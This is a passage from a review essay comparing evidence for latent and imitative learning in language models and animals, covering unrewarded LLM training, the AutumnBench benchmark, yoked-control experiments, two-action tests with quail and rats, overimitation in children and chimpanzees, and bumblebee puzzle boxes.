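They then added a retrieval system designed to always put relevant earlier experiences back into the model's input. This improved performance on many of these problems, which shows that the models can often use the information when it is in their input. It doesn't show that the trained network had stored the information in a form it couldn't access, because the retrieval system supplied it from outside. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that models sometimes combine facts from separate training documents, though usually not very reliably.

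### Training on unchecked answers

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim the opposite, that language models do show latent learning. They gave open models questions, mostly in mathematics, and had each model write several answers to each. In ordinary reward training, a program checks the answers and makes the better ones more likely. In their unrewarded phase, the program made all the model's answers more likely without checking them, while keeping the model from drifting too far from its starting point. They then began to reward correct answers.

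The models improved without any checking. Average scores on six mathematics tests rose from 9.4 to 22.3 per cent for Meta's Llama 8B and from 49.0 to 52.0 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen 7B. After the rewarded phase, Llama reached 41.3 per cent and Qwen 55.6 per cent, compared with 40.6 and 54.8 per cent for copies rewarded throughout.

This is an interesting result about training, but it does not measure what Tolman measured. His rats could see where each turn of the maze led, whereas the models saw only the questions and their own answers, so in the mathematics experiments there was no new information about the world to learn. The phase was also not really free of reward, because giving every answer the same positive weight strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Llama 8B's score on school mathematics problems rose from 23.0 to 64.4 per cent without any feedback on which answers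 were right. It must already have been able to solve many of these problems, and may mainly have become more consistent in how it wrote its answers.

Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that unrewarded training helps. But the proof relies mostly on the assumption that the model producing the answers already favours the better ones more than a reference model does.

The later advantage over ordinary reward training is also small, between 0.4 and 3.1 points on average across the six models. For Qwen 1.5B, which gained the most, 2.5 of the 3.1 points come from two competition tests with 30 and 40 problems, with three more correct answers on one and two more on the other.

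### Exploring first and finding out the goal later

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Tolman's design. In its WorldTest procedure, an agent first explores an environment without a score or a goal. The agent can reset the environment to its starting state at any time and decides when to stop exploring. It then faces a problem whose solution depends on how the whole environment works.

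Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small worlds made of coloured squares, including simple games and simulations of plant growth. Each world comes with three problems:

- choosing the correct content for the hidden part of a final picture
- noticing when one of the rules changes
- reaching a target arrangement by a series of actions

The study compared 517 people with five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a Qwen3 model. People outscored all five on every kind of problem. They also explored differently. People used about an eighth of their actions to reset and another eighth to wait and see what happened, while the two together made up no more than 7 per cent of any model's actions. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would if they wanted to change one thing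 and compare the results. The models also sometimes stuck to rules they had inferred even when the test contradicted those rules.

The comparison favours people in some ways. For each problem, the "human" score was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, a good performance rather than a typical one, while each model had a single attempt. People also saw moving pictures, while the models received lists of colour words. However, the models had unlimited time between steps. The tests were not entirely latent, because the kind of problem that would follow was already known during exploration.

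The gap in these 2025 scores is a poor guide to current models. On a different test, a long board game, Epoch AI at first found that models played far below expert level and hardly improved with practice. By the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models on average scored above the median person. These results don't show how current models would do on AutumnBench or whether they now explore more systematically.

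### The same rewards whatever the answer

Experimenters can also separate an act from its result by giving two subjects the same rewards and letting only one of them influence when the rewards come. The other subject is a yoked control. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier used this design to give electric shocks to pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could stop a shock by pushing a panel with its head. The yoked dog got the same number of shocks, of the same length, but pushing its panel had no effect. A day later, most of the yoked dogs failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier, while the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks learned normally. Seligman and Maier thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, and called this learned helplessness. They later argued instead that passivity is the default response, and that the dogs with working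 panels had learned to overcome it.

No two dogs are exactly alike, which can bias a yoked experiment because one dog's presses end the shocks for both. Schulz (2026) avoided this problem in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* by using identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The copies played a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy in each pair got a reward 90 per cent of the time after answering B and then A, and 10 per cent of the time after anything else. The other, yoked copy got the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Schulz then kept only the copies' weights, the numbers that training had changed, and trained both copies on a new version of the game with different letters.

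Averaged over four target sequences, the copies with control gained 4.0 percentage points more than their yoked twins, and did better in all eight pairs. In a further set of runs, Schulz used copies trained without any rewards in the first phase as a baseline. The copies with control gained 3.8 points more than this baseline, while the yoked copies gained about the same as it. The difference was therefore mostly a benefit of having control rather than harm from lacking it. In the dog experiments, by contrast, the yoked dogs did worse than dogs that had never been shocked.

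But the twins had also practised different things. The copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and the yoked copies in 634. Copies that trained on the same answers without the individual rewards got much of the benefit. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore wrote all the answers in advance, so both twins trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards. One twin was rewarded only after B and then A, and the other was rewarded in games chosen without regard to the answers. In all 16 pairs, the twin whose rewards depended on its answers learned a new, rather different task faster, by an average of 8.7 points.

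This is good evidence that the link between answers and rewards affects later learning, but not that the model represents that link. The copies in the second experiment did not choose their own answers. When rewards consistently follow one sequence, training keeps pushing the weights in one direction; otherwise, it pushes them in many. Schulz leaves open whether this steady push is enough to produce the benefit. If it is, the copies behave differently because of the rewards their answers used to bring but have no record of those rewards, much like an animal acting from habit.

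### Results that a model may have read about

A language model's training data may include a great deal of text about learned helplessness. Schulz and Scheuber argue that results from language models therefore have a rival explanation that results from animals don't. The model may produce the expected result by extrapolating from texts that describe how people or animals behave in such situations.

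The main example is a study in which GPT-4 filled in a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read accounts of traumatic events and fell when a relaxation text followed. GPT-4 may have been in some state like anxiety, or it may have continued the text the way writing about trauma usually continues.

To test this, Schulz and Scheuber propose having at least two models from other developers read the same material and predict how a person would score afterwards, and how a model would. If these models predict the size and direction of the change, the original experiment cannot distinguish a state from an extrapolation. When Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety study, models from three other developers predicted both the rise and the fall. This does not show that GPT-4 lacked the state, because a model that had it might well give the same scores.

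A forecast doesn't work when the change comes from training, because the other models have no text to read. Schulz and Scheuber propose using a told copy instead. The experimenter takes the model from before training and has it read a description of the training history, or the training examples themselves. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, a description was enough to produce the result. If it behaves differently, but can use such descriptions in other tasks, the training did something that reading about it could not.

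Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps made a similar comparison in people, teaching three groups to fear a face. One group got a shock after seeing it, another watched somebody else get a shock, and the third was only told that a shock would follow. All three sweated more when they saw the face. But when it appeared too briefly to see consciously, only the people who had felt or watched the shocks reacted.

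Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies on models trained on text used a forecast or a told copy to rule out extrapolation, and neither did Schulz's own yoked experiment. Nobody has tested whether extrapolation explains that experiment's result, but it seems less likely there than in the anxiety study, because the yoked copies never read that their answers made no difference and the experiment measured how fast they learned.

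They also propose a devaluation experiment. GPT-3 had already shown signs of planning in a choice task presented as text, but a model's training data may include descriptions of such tasks, and choices alone cannot rule out sophisticated habits. In the new experiment, two identical copies of an agent would learn by trial and error which response to each cue earns which outcome, one training briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenter would then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless, and test both copies without feedback.

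The purpose is to compare two explanations of why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, in one experiment, kept responding for outcomes they knew were worthless. They may have weak goal-directed control, meaning a poor record of which response earns which outcome, or their habits may be too strong. The two explanations predict different things of an agent that goes on responding:

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
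|---|---|---|
| Short or long training | Ignores devaluation after both | Ignores devaluation only after long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| Switching off the pathway from cue to response | Still ignores devaluation | Becomes sensitive to devaluation |

A model might produce some of the behaviour in the first two rows because it was trained on texts about habits. The test in the last row is more informative because the experimenter changes the network but not its input, so the model has nothing new to extrapolate from. But this test is possible only if the agent has separate pathways for habits and for goal-directed choice, and a trained language model may not have them.

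The experimenter would also need to check that the devaluation had worked. In ordinary training, a reward is a number that a program uses to adjust the model's weights, and the model may not represent it as a result worth having. A model that kept responding might therefore be acting out of habit, or it might never have valued the outcome. Adams and Dickinson could check that their rats had come to dislike the food. With a language model, the experimenter could offer the two outcomes directly, without requiring the trained response, and see whether the model now avoids the devalued one.

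## Copying a movement: quail, rats and pigeons that watched another animal

An animal might learn what an act brings by watching another animal do it. Thorndike tested cats, dogs and chicks for this and found no sign of it. But even if cat 5 had learned to pull the string sooner than cats that had watched nothing, he could not have concluded that it was imitating cat 2. Several other processes can lead an observer to do what it has seen:

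- Company can make an animal more active, an effect that psychologists call social facilitation. Heyes, Ray and colleagues (2000), in *Stimulus Enhancement*, describe a 1971 experiment in which rats learned to press a lever faster when they could see another rat. It made no difference whether the other rat pressed a lever and ate or only ate.
- An animal may go to a place because another animal is there or has left its scent there (local enhancement). Rats, for example, tend to feed where other rats have fed.
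- Seeing another animal handle an object can attract the observer to that object (stimulus enhancement). Heyes's group let rats watch another rat press one of two levers. The observers later preferred the same lever, but rats that had sat behind a metal screen did not. Both groups used levers that the demonstrator had just handled, so scent cannot explain the difference.
- The sight of species-typical behaviour can trigger the same behaviour in the observer, which *Avian Visual Cognition* describes as contagion. The jumping sheep that Thorndike discussed may be an example.
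- The observer may learn how an object works, whatever movement the demonstrator used. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* includes this among the rivals to imitation, and it is a form of emulation. A rat might see that food comes when a lever goes down, and then push the lever down in its own way.

A kitten that goes to a lever because its mother was there will press it by accident sooner than a kitten that wanders about, and can then form a habit of pressing it through trial and error. The kittens that learned faster after watching their mothers may have learned this way.

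### One treadle and two ways to press it

The two-action test rules out most of these explanations. All the observers watch another animal work the same object for the same reward, but half see one method and half see another. The experimenter then gives them the object, rewards both methods, and compares the methods the two groups use. Another animal's presence, food or a moving object may lead an observer to work the object sooner, but none of them gives it a reason to prefer the method it saw. The test is based on a 1965 experiment with budgerigars.

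In 1996, Chana Akins and Thomas Zentall used the test with Japanese quail, which could press a treadle, a small metal plate just above the floor, by pecking it or stepping on it. The quail mostly used the action they had watched. Akins and Zentall (1998), in *Imitation in Japanese quail*, found the same result and added three groups. Each observer watched for five minutes and then had ten minutes with the treadle. The table leaves out five birds that hardly pressed the treadle.

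| What the observer watched | Birds | Presses made with the beak |
|---|---|---|
| Pecking, followed by food | 5 | 84% |
| Stepping, followed by food | 6 | 16% |
| A quail that ate but did not press the treadle | 6 | 30% |
| Pecking, without food | 5 | 59% |
| Stepping, without food | 5 | 46% |

The first two groups both saw a quail, saw it eat and saw the treadle go down, so neither social facilitation, enhancement nor learning that a lowered treadle brings food can explain the difference between 84 and 16 per cent. The quail whose demonstrator only ate show how often birds peck when they discover the treadle for themselves. Their figure was 30 per cent, which suggests that watching pecking had a large effect. The effect of watching stepping is less certain, because with so few birds the difference between 30 and 16 per cent could easily be due to chance.

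A peck is shorter than a step, so the treadle may have moved slightly differently for the two groups. McGregor, Saggerson and colleagues (2006) later put a shield around the plate to hide its movement from the side (*Blind imitation in pigeons, Columba livia*). The pigeons still tended to use the method they had watched.

Contagion, an immediate reaction to seeing another bird peck or step, is harder to exclude because quail do both without training. But the observers did not get the treadle until the demonstrator had left, and Dorrance and Zentall (2001) found in *Imitative learning in Japanese quail (Coturnix japonica) depends on the motivational state* that quail still matched their demonstrators after a half-hour delay. Such a reaction should not last that long.

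Some researchers would still not call this imitation. *Two-action task, testing imitative social learning in kea (Nestor notabilis)* (Suwandschieff, Wein and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition that requires the copied act to be new or otherwise improbable, and pecking is neither for a quail. At most, the quail learned from the demonstration which of two familiar movements to use on the treadle.

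### The scent on the joystick

In 1990, Heyes and G. R. Dawson published a version of the test for rats. A demonstrator pushed a hanging joystick left or right and got food for 50 pushes, while an observer faced it through wire mesh. The observer then took the demonstrator's place and got food for pushing either way. Observers tended to push in the same direction as their demonstrators.

The rats faced each other, so when the demonstrator pushed a joystick to its own left, the observer saw it move right. An observer that had learned only that movement to the right comes before food should have pushed right, failing to match the demonstrator. In 1992, Heyes and her colleagues moved the joystick to an adjacent wall before the test, so that a matching push sent it towards a different part of the chamber. The observers still matched the demonstrator, which seemed to show that they had copied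 the direction of the push relative to the body.

Many attempts to repeat the effect failed, though, and one analysis estimated that an experiment would need at least 33 observers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The researchers also noticed that rats were more likely to match the demonstrator when there was a lemon-grass scent below the joystick, which made them reconsider how other smells might affect the rats' behaviour. A rat that pushes a joystick to the left mainly touches the joystick's right side, and may leave saliva and food particles there. If the next rat sniffs that side, it is in a good position to push the joystick to the left as well.

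Mitchell, Heyes and colleagues (1999), in *Limitations of a Bidirectional Control Procedure for the Investigation of Imitation*, tested this with 48 observer rats. After the demonstration, they turned the joystick 180 degrees for half of the rats, which moved any scent to the other side. For the rest, they turned it 90 degrees and back again. Both groups had watched the same thing, so if rats copy what they see, both should have pushed in the demonstrator's direction. If rats follow scent, those with the rotated joystick should have pushed the opposite way. If they do both, the two tendencies should have at least partly cancelled out in that group.

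The rats with the unreversed joystick tended to push it the same way as their demonstrators. Those with the reversed joystick tended to push it the opposite way, and this tendency was at least as strong. Scent could therefore have produced the whole effect. It could also explain the 1992 result, because the scented side moves with the joystick.

The original experiment was well designed in that observers of left pushes and observers of right pushes had the same company, food and object. But pushing in one direction also left scent on one side, so changing what the observer saw also changed what it later smelled. Even a good comparison between two movements can fail because the movements leave different traces.

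The rats may still have learned something from watching. Only 34 observers remained in the analysis, too few to measure the effects of sight and scent precisely. Mitchell and colleagues also describe earlier results that scent does not easily explain. In one experiment, rats that had learned to push one way gave up sooner after seeing another rat push that way without reward than after seeing it push the other way. For scent to explain this, it would have to repel rats in this experiment but attract them in some others. In another experiment, observers pushed the same way as the demonstrator when each of its pushes had brought a tone and food, but not when each had brought food alone, although the demonstrator should have left food on the joystick in both cases.

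The best evidence for learning by watching comes from experiments that used separate joysticks for demonstrations and tests, so the demonstrator's scent on the joystick could not have guided the observers. Rats that had watched another rat push a joystick pushed theirs in the same direction, while rats that had watched a joystick move by itself showed no preference for either direction.

In *Rats smell*, Campbell and Heyes (2002) then separated sight from scent using a lever that rats could move up or down. In their first experiment, half the observers sat behind a metal screen during the demonstration. These rats still tended to move the lever in the same direction as the demonstrator, while the rats with a clear view did not reliably do so. In the second experiment, each of 64 rats watched one demonstrator and then moved to a box where a different rat had just used the lever. The observers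 tended to move the lever in the same direction as the rat whose scent was on it and in the opposite direction to the rat they had watched, though neither tendency appeared in every group. Campbell and Heyes suggested that the observers had connected food with the lever's return to its resting position. They concluded that scent affects rats too unpredictably for them to be promising subjects for imitation research.

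Scent is a less likely explanation for the quail, because birds rely more on sight. Campbell and Heyes also describe a marmoset study with a control that the early rat experiments lacked. Marmosets that had watched another open food canisters with its mouth sometimes used their mouths too, while those that had watched one use its hands never did. Marmosets that had watched nothing rarely used their mouths, even on canisters that another marmoset had already opened that way, so traces on the canisters were not enough to produce the effect.

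### Whether the observer learned about the food

A quail that pecks a treadle after watching another quail peck it may have learned that pecking brings food, or it may only have linked the treadle with pecking. The two-action test gives the same result in both cases.

The figures for quail that watched unrewarded demonstrators, 59 and 46 per cent, did not differ reliably. Akins and Zentall concluded that a quail imitates only if it sees food follow the act. The finding is some evidence that the birds learned about the result of the act, but the sight of food may instead have motivated them to imitate or kept their attention on the demonstrator.

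The same problem affects Dorrance and Zentall's experiment, in which they fed some quail before the demonstration and kept others hungry. Only the hungry quail imitated, whether the test came immediately or half an hour later. Perhaps the fed birds knew that pecking would bring food and did not want any. But McGregor and colleagues point out that hungry quail may watch a feeding bird more closely. The fed quail were probably still full during the test, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hunger on watching from its effect on acting. An experimenter could separate them by letting hungry birds watch and then feeding them before the test. If the birds had learned the act as a way to get food, they should then be less likely to copy it.

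Saggerson, George and Honey (2005), in *Imitative learning of stimulus-response and response-outcome associations in pigeons*, used outcome devaluation in their third experiment, which had three stages:

1. Pigeons watched demonstrators get food lit by one colour for pecking and food lit by another colour for stepping. For example, pecking might bring red-lit food and stepping green-lit food.
2. The observers then received food in red light, and saw green light repeatedly without any food.
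3. In the test, they could peck or step on a plate, with neither colour present and no food for either act.

The pigeons did less of the act (stepping, in this example) that had brought the demonstrator the devalued outcome. They had never earned either outcome themselves, so they seem to have learned which act went with which outcome by watching the demonstrator, then combined this with what they later learned about the colours.

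McGregor, Saggerson and colleagues offer another explanation. The demonstrator stepped when the light was green, so the observer may have learned a link from green light to stepping. In the second stage, the green light may have prompted the observer to step, and the absence of food would have weakened that link. The red light may have prompted pecking, and food would have strengthened the link between them. The pigeon would then prefer pecking without any record of what either act brings. Pigeons do sometimes peck or step while watching another bird do so, which makes this explanation more plausible. However, the final test had no coloured light, so it is unclear why a link from green light to stepping should have affected it. A cleaner experiment might use two kinds of grain and let the observers eat their fill of one before the test.

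### Pigeons that copied unrewarded acts

McGregor and colleagues looked for the opposite result, imitation that occurs regardless of the act's outcome. They first trained 16 pigeons to peck and to step on a plate for food. Only one act brought food at a time, and the rewarded act changed every seven minutes. The birds could tell which act was currently rewarded only by trying one.

Each pigeon then watched another pigeon peck or step for ten minutes without getting any food. The experimenters cleaned the plate and gave the observer ten minutes with it, also without food. Pigeons that had watched pecking made 56 per cent of their responses with the beak, compared with 26 per cent for those that had watched stepping. If they had been using the results they had seen, they should if anything have favoured the other act, because in training an unrewarded peck had been a sign that stepping would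 bring food.

In a second experiment, each observer watched a demonstrator that got food often and, on another occasion, one that got it rarely. The demonstrators made 150 trained responses each time and received an average of about 79 rewards when food was frequent and about three when it was rare.

| How often the demonstrator got food | Pecks after watching pecking | Pecks after watching stepping |
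|---|---|---|
| Often | 62% | 38% |
| Rarely | 54% | 32% |

The observers did notice the food, since they pecked and stepped about twice as much in total after watching a demonstrator that got it often. But the difference between the groups was nearly the same in both conditions. Watching another bird eat made the pigeons more active but no more likely to copy.

McGregor and colleagues call this blind imitation. The result shows that pigeons can copy an act without expecting it to bring food, but not that they always do. These pigeons had already learned that both acts could bring food, and birds new to the plate may pay more attention to what the demonstrator gets. The pigeon and quail results also conflict less than they seem to. The quail that watched unrewarded demonstrators slightly favoured the act they had seen, and with five birds in each group, the experiment could easily have missed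 a modest effect.

### Learned links between seeing and doing

Even an animal that imitates without understanding must turn what it sees into a movement. A pigeon that watches another step onto a plate sees a body rise and a foot come down. When it steps onto the plate itself, it usually isn't looking at its feet, and it sees the floor from slightly higher up. Some psychologists have thought that imitation requires an animal to imagine itself in another's place. Akins and Zentall doubted that quail can do this but had no adequate alternative explanation.

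Heyes argues in *Imitation* that learned associations are enough to explain how an animal copies a movement. Birds in a group often do the same thing at the same time, so a pigeon will often see another bird stepping while it steps itself. Each time, the link between seeing the movement and making it gets stronger, until seeing another bird step makes the pigeon more likely to step. The pigeon does not need to know that the two movements are alike, or what either of them achieves.

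According to McGregor and colleagues, domestic fowl do things together often enough to form such links for a range of behaviours. *Associative sequence learning* (Catmur, Walsh and Heyes, 2009) reviews evidence that this kind of experience is critical to the development of imitation in people. The psychologist Richard Byrne has proposed instead that seeing an act briefly activates an existing record of it, so the connection does not have to be learned. McGregor and colleagues reply that this should work mainly for acts that look similar whether an animal is performing them or watching them, which stepping does not. They add that the effect should fade quickly, yet they cite a study in which birds still imitated after 22 hours.

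*What's Special about Human Imitation?*, a comparison of people with apes raised among humans, makes a more general objection. If all imitation relies on the same associative processes, an individual that is good at one kind should be good at others, but success in one kind did not carry over to others. Heyes's theory can partly explain this, because an animal has to learn a separate link for each movement and may have had the right experience for only some of them. The objection is stronger for tasks that involve similar movements and similar visual input.

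An animal can also associate a copied act with a signal. In the first two experiments by Saggerson and colleagues, pigeons watched a demonstrator do one act during one signal and a different act during another. When the observers later met the same signals, their responses depended on what the demonstrator had done. In a 2025 experiment, *Third-party imitation is not restricted to humans*, six birds learned to do an average of 4.2 out of five acts on command after watching others, compared with 2.2 for five control birds. The average excludes a seventh observer that learned none of the acts; including it would lower the figure to about 3.6. Watching evidently helped, but a bird can learn which act goes with which command without knowing why anyone would want the act done.

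If Heyes is right, an animal can imitate an act without understanding what it does. An animal that does understand may still have no reason to imitate. In a two-action test, both methods of lowering the treadle bring food, so a quail that has learned from watching that a lowered treadle brings food can use whichever method it finds easier. If every quail did this, the two groups would not differ, and the experiment would find no imitation even though all the birds had learned something useful. Because emulation would not make the groups differ, the test rules it out as an explanation of matching but cannot detect it.

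Campbell and Heyes describe four chimpanzees that watched a person open a transparent box of food by removing two bolts and two T-shaped bars. Two saw the bolts come out first, and two saw the bars come out first. In each pair, one saw the person twist and pull the bolts, and the other saw the person poke them. The chimpanzees later worked on the fastenings in the order they had seen, but did not copy how the person had handled them. They may have learned what had to come off and used their own methods to remove it, or four animals may have been too few to reveal any copying of the movements.

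## Copying a solution: children, chimpanzees and bumblebees with puzzle boxes

Two-action tests cannot detect emulation. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, therefore added useless acts to the demonstration. An observer that copies the movements should repeat the useless acts, while one that is trying to get the result, and can see which acts produce it, should leave them out.

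### An opaque box and a clear one

The box had a hole in the top behind a bolt and a hole in the front behind a door. Food lay at the bottom of a tube that sloped down from the front hole. The demonstrator hit the bolt three times with a metal rod, removed the bolt and pushed the rod into the top hole, where a barrier stopped it from reaching the food. The demonstrator then opened the door, pushed the rod into the front hole and pulled out the food.

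This box came in two versions, one opaque and one clear. Anyone watching the clear one could see the rod stop at the barrier. The tube was black in both versions, and the experimenters wrapped the food in black plastic, so the clear walls did not reveal where the food was.

The subjects were 12 wild-born chimpanzees aged two to six, at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 Scottish nursery children aged three and four. The chimpanzees worked for food and the children for a sticker. Each subject saw three demonstrations before its first turn and one more before each of the next two turns. Half started with the opaque box and half with the clear one, and then they switched. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

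| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box almost stopped using the top hole once they could see inside. Those that began with the clear box mostly went on ignoring the top hole when the box was opaque, apparently because they remembered what they had seen. Seeing inside made no reliable difference to what the children did.

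In two further tests, the same chimpanzees chose between two rakes. The median chimpanzee chose correctly 80 per cent of the time when only one rake would touch the food, and 75 per cent when a clear barrier blocked one rake, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. As Horner and Whiten acknowledge, a general rule that a tool has to touch the food could explain both these choices and why the chimpanzees dropped the useless acts.

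We can be less sure that the chimpanzees were imitating when they used the top hole of the opaque box. Every chimpanzee saw a demonstration, so nobody knows how often an untaught one would have poked a rod into that hole just to find out what was there. The door is better evidence of imitation, because it could either lift or slide. Chimpanzees that had seen it lifted nearly always lifted it (a median of 96 per cent), compared with 33 per cent for those that had seen it slide. They seem to have copied the demonstrator's useful acts and ignored those they could see were useless.

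The children copied more exactly, but the chimpanzees' behaviour depended more on what they could see of how the box worked. An agent can reproduce a whole sequence without any record of what each step does, but it needs some such record to leave out the right steps. Exact copying is therefore poor evidence either that an agent knows what each step does or that it doesn't, since a child may see that the rod hits a barrier and copy the act for some other reason.

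### Why children copy useless acts

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour and argued that it comes from a mistaken belief. They proposed that a child who watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically takes each act to be part of how the object works. This would usually be a good way to learn, because the workings of many human tools are hidden.

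To test this, they tried hard to stop children copying. They first taught 63 children aged three to five to point out "silly" acts, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for getting it right. An experimenter then used both useful and useless acts to get a toy turtle out of some largely transparent objects, and left the room. The children still copied the useless acts, and those who had been best at spotting silly acts copied just as much. Only a small minority of children who had seen no demonstration used the useless parts, so the objects were not too hard for children to work out.

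Children also kept copying after the experimenter told them to watch for silly acts and leave them out. In another test, the experimenter said the study was over and hurriedly asked the child to check that the turtles were back inside. Copying fell for one of the three objects but stayed well above the level of the untaught children.

The children copied even though Horner and Whiten had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and left them alone with the box. Horner and Whiten took these precautions because children might copy for social reasons, either to please the adult or because they thought copying was the game, as children in the pilot study had said it was.

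Lyons and colleagues tested the social explanation more directly. They used an object with two halves and had an adult do something useless to one half and something useful to the other. When a connector joined the halves, children often copied the useless act. Without the connector, they did it no more often than untaught children would by chance. The gap should make it hard to believe that the useless act helped, since even infants are surprised when one object seems to move another without touching it, but it should not matter to a child who simply enjoys copying.

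This result favours the mistaken-belief explanation, but only 29 children took part, and the gap might also matter for a social reason. A child who copies because "this is how people open this thing" may not see an act on a separate object as part of opening it.

Mistaken belief is a weaker explanation for copying in older children. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62 per cent of the children copied a useless act at least once, and copying increased with age, although older children should be better at seeing what an act does. Children who copied the act also rated it as sillier than the others did, so they are unlikely to have thought it was necessary. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) concluded from their own experiments that children treat such acts as a norm, the proper way to do the task, and that this explains the copying better than confusion about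 causes or a wish to bond with the demonstrator.

The wish to bond seems too simple an explanation for over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, a 2021 study, found that children at first copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally, and began to prefer the kind one only after they knew of several solutions. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that both children and adults copied useless acts when they did not know they were in an experiment and had no contact with the person they copied.

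A child might also copy because they reasonably trust the adult. If an adult who seems to know the object does something deliberately three times in a row, there may be a reason for it, and copying it takes only a few seconds. Horner and Whiten mention an earlier study in which three-year-olds saw a useless act only once, heard the demonstrator say "Oops", and left it out. In *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues found that children's copying depends on the evidence of which sequences work and whether the demonstrator appears to be teaching. But trust does not easily explain why children who had just watched the same adult do one pointless thing after another still copied the next one.

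None of these explanations fits all the results, and different ones may hold at different ages. We therefore can't infer much about what a copier believes just from seeing it copy a useless act. In *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, Mackie and Huber (2024) also found this kind of copying in dogs. They first let some dogs find out for themselves how to get a ball from a bucket, so the dogs could learn that stepping on a nearby box did nothing. These dogs still stepped on the box after watching their caregivers do it.

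### Objects that move by themselves

Chimpanzees that opened the clear box efficiently may have learned only what result was possible and where. Researchers test whether an animal can learn from the result alone by showing it the object moving as it would in a demonstration, but with no demonstrator moving it. *The importance of witnessed agency in chimpanzee social learning of tool use* (Hopper, Lambeth and colleagues, 2014) calls this a ghost display. In *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, for example, the experimenters raised a stone hammer on clear fishing line and dropped it on a nut.

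An observer that succeeds after a ghost display cannot have copied a body movement, but it may have learned nothing about the result either. The moving part may just have caught its attention, and it may then have worked out the rest by trial and error. *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning* describes a box with a sliding door that all eight chimpanzees and all eight children opened after a ghost display, but none of eight squirrel monkeys did. The successes include subjects that slid the door the opposite way from the display, so the chimpanzees and children may just have found the door easy to open.

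Matching the direction in which a door moved is better evidence of copying than just opening it. According to *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*, two-year-old children who had watched a door move by itself moved it the same way, while great apes opened it without matching the direction. The children must have remembered something about how the door had moved.

Failure to learn from a ghost display is ambiguous as well, because the display removes more than the demonstrator's movements. It also removes the companion, any sign that someone wants something, and often anyone who gets the food. The macaque study suggests that the missing reward matters. Its monkeys learned from a computer's choices when the watching monkey got a reward after them, and the researchers suspected that earlier ghost displays had failed because they lacked such a clear link between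 choice and reward.

In *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010) had a person demonstrate a solution using a different action from the one the chimpanzees would need. A peanut lay in a tube too deep to reach into, but a chimpanzee could float it up by spitting water into the tube. Some chimpanzees watched a person pour in water from a bottle. They saw the water rise and the peanut come up but saw no spitting, so any that then spat into the tube had to supply that movement themselves. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees can learn in this way.

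### The animals that nobody taught

A few chimpanzees had already floated the peanut without seeing anyone do it. This is a general problem for studies of copying, because if an animal can find a solution alone, a demonstration may only draw it to the right place or show it that food is available, and the animal may then produce the solution itself. In *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) call behaviours that an animal can produce without copying "latent solutions", and propose that ape cultures consist largely or entirely of them. On this view, neighbouring groups could differ in their habits even if no ape had copied how to do anything.

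The objection applies even to well-designed experiments. Horner et al. (2006) trained one chimpanzee to lift a door to get food and another to slide it. A different chimpanzee watched each of them and was then watched by the next, and so on along chains of six and five animals. The last chimpanzee in each chain still used the original method. The chimpanzees must have learned something from the ones they watched, or the chains would not have stayed different. But several chimpanzees that had seen no demonstration discovered one of the methods on their own, so the observers may only have learned which of two easy solutions to try. The same doubt applies to the quail that pecked or stepped on a treadle.

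The review *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an experiment in which untaught chimpanzees eventually found all but two of the methods of getting the bait.

To meet the objection, researchers need a task that untaught animals fail despite plenty of time and interest, but that other animals learn after watching it done. Two studies published on the same day in March 2024 were designed to provide such a task.

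### Bumblebees and a blocked tab

Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, gave bumblebees a box that opened with a single push. Bees learned the method their demonstrator used, but some untaught bees opened the box too. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, therefore added a step. Sugar solution lay under a clear lid, which turned when a bee pushed a red tab. A blue tab blocked the red one, so the bee first had to push the blue tab aside, and it received no reward for that step.

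Three colonies had the box for three hours a day without a demonstrator, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24. No bee opened it. One bee pushed a blue tab all the way, but did not follow this up or repeat it.

The demonstrators were hard to train. They readily learned to push the red tab but would not touch the blue one until the experimenters put sugar under it too, which they then had to withdraw gradually. Fifteen untaught bees each foraged alongside a trained one for 30 to 40 sessions, at most about 13 hours in all. Each then took a test alone with no reward, and five opened the box.

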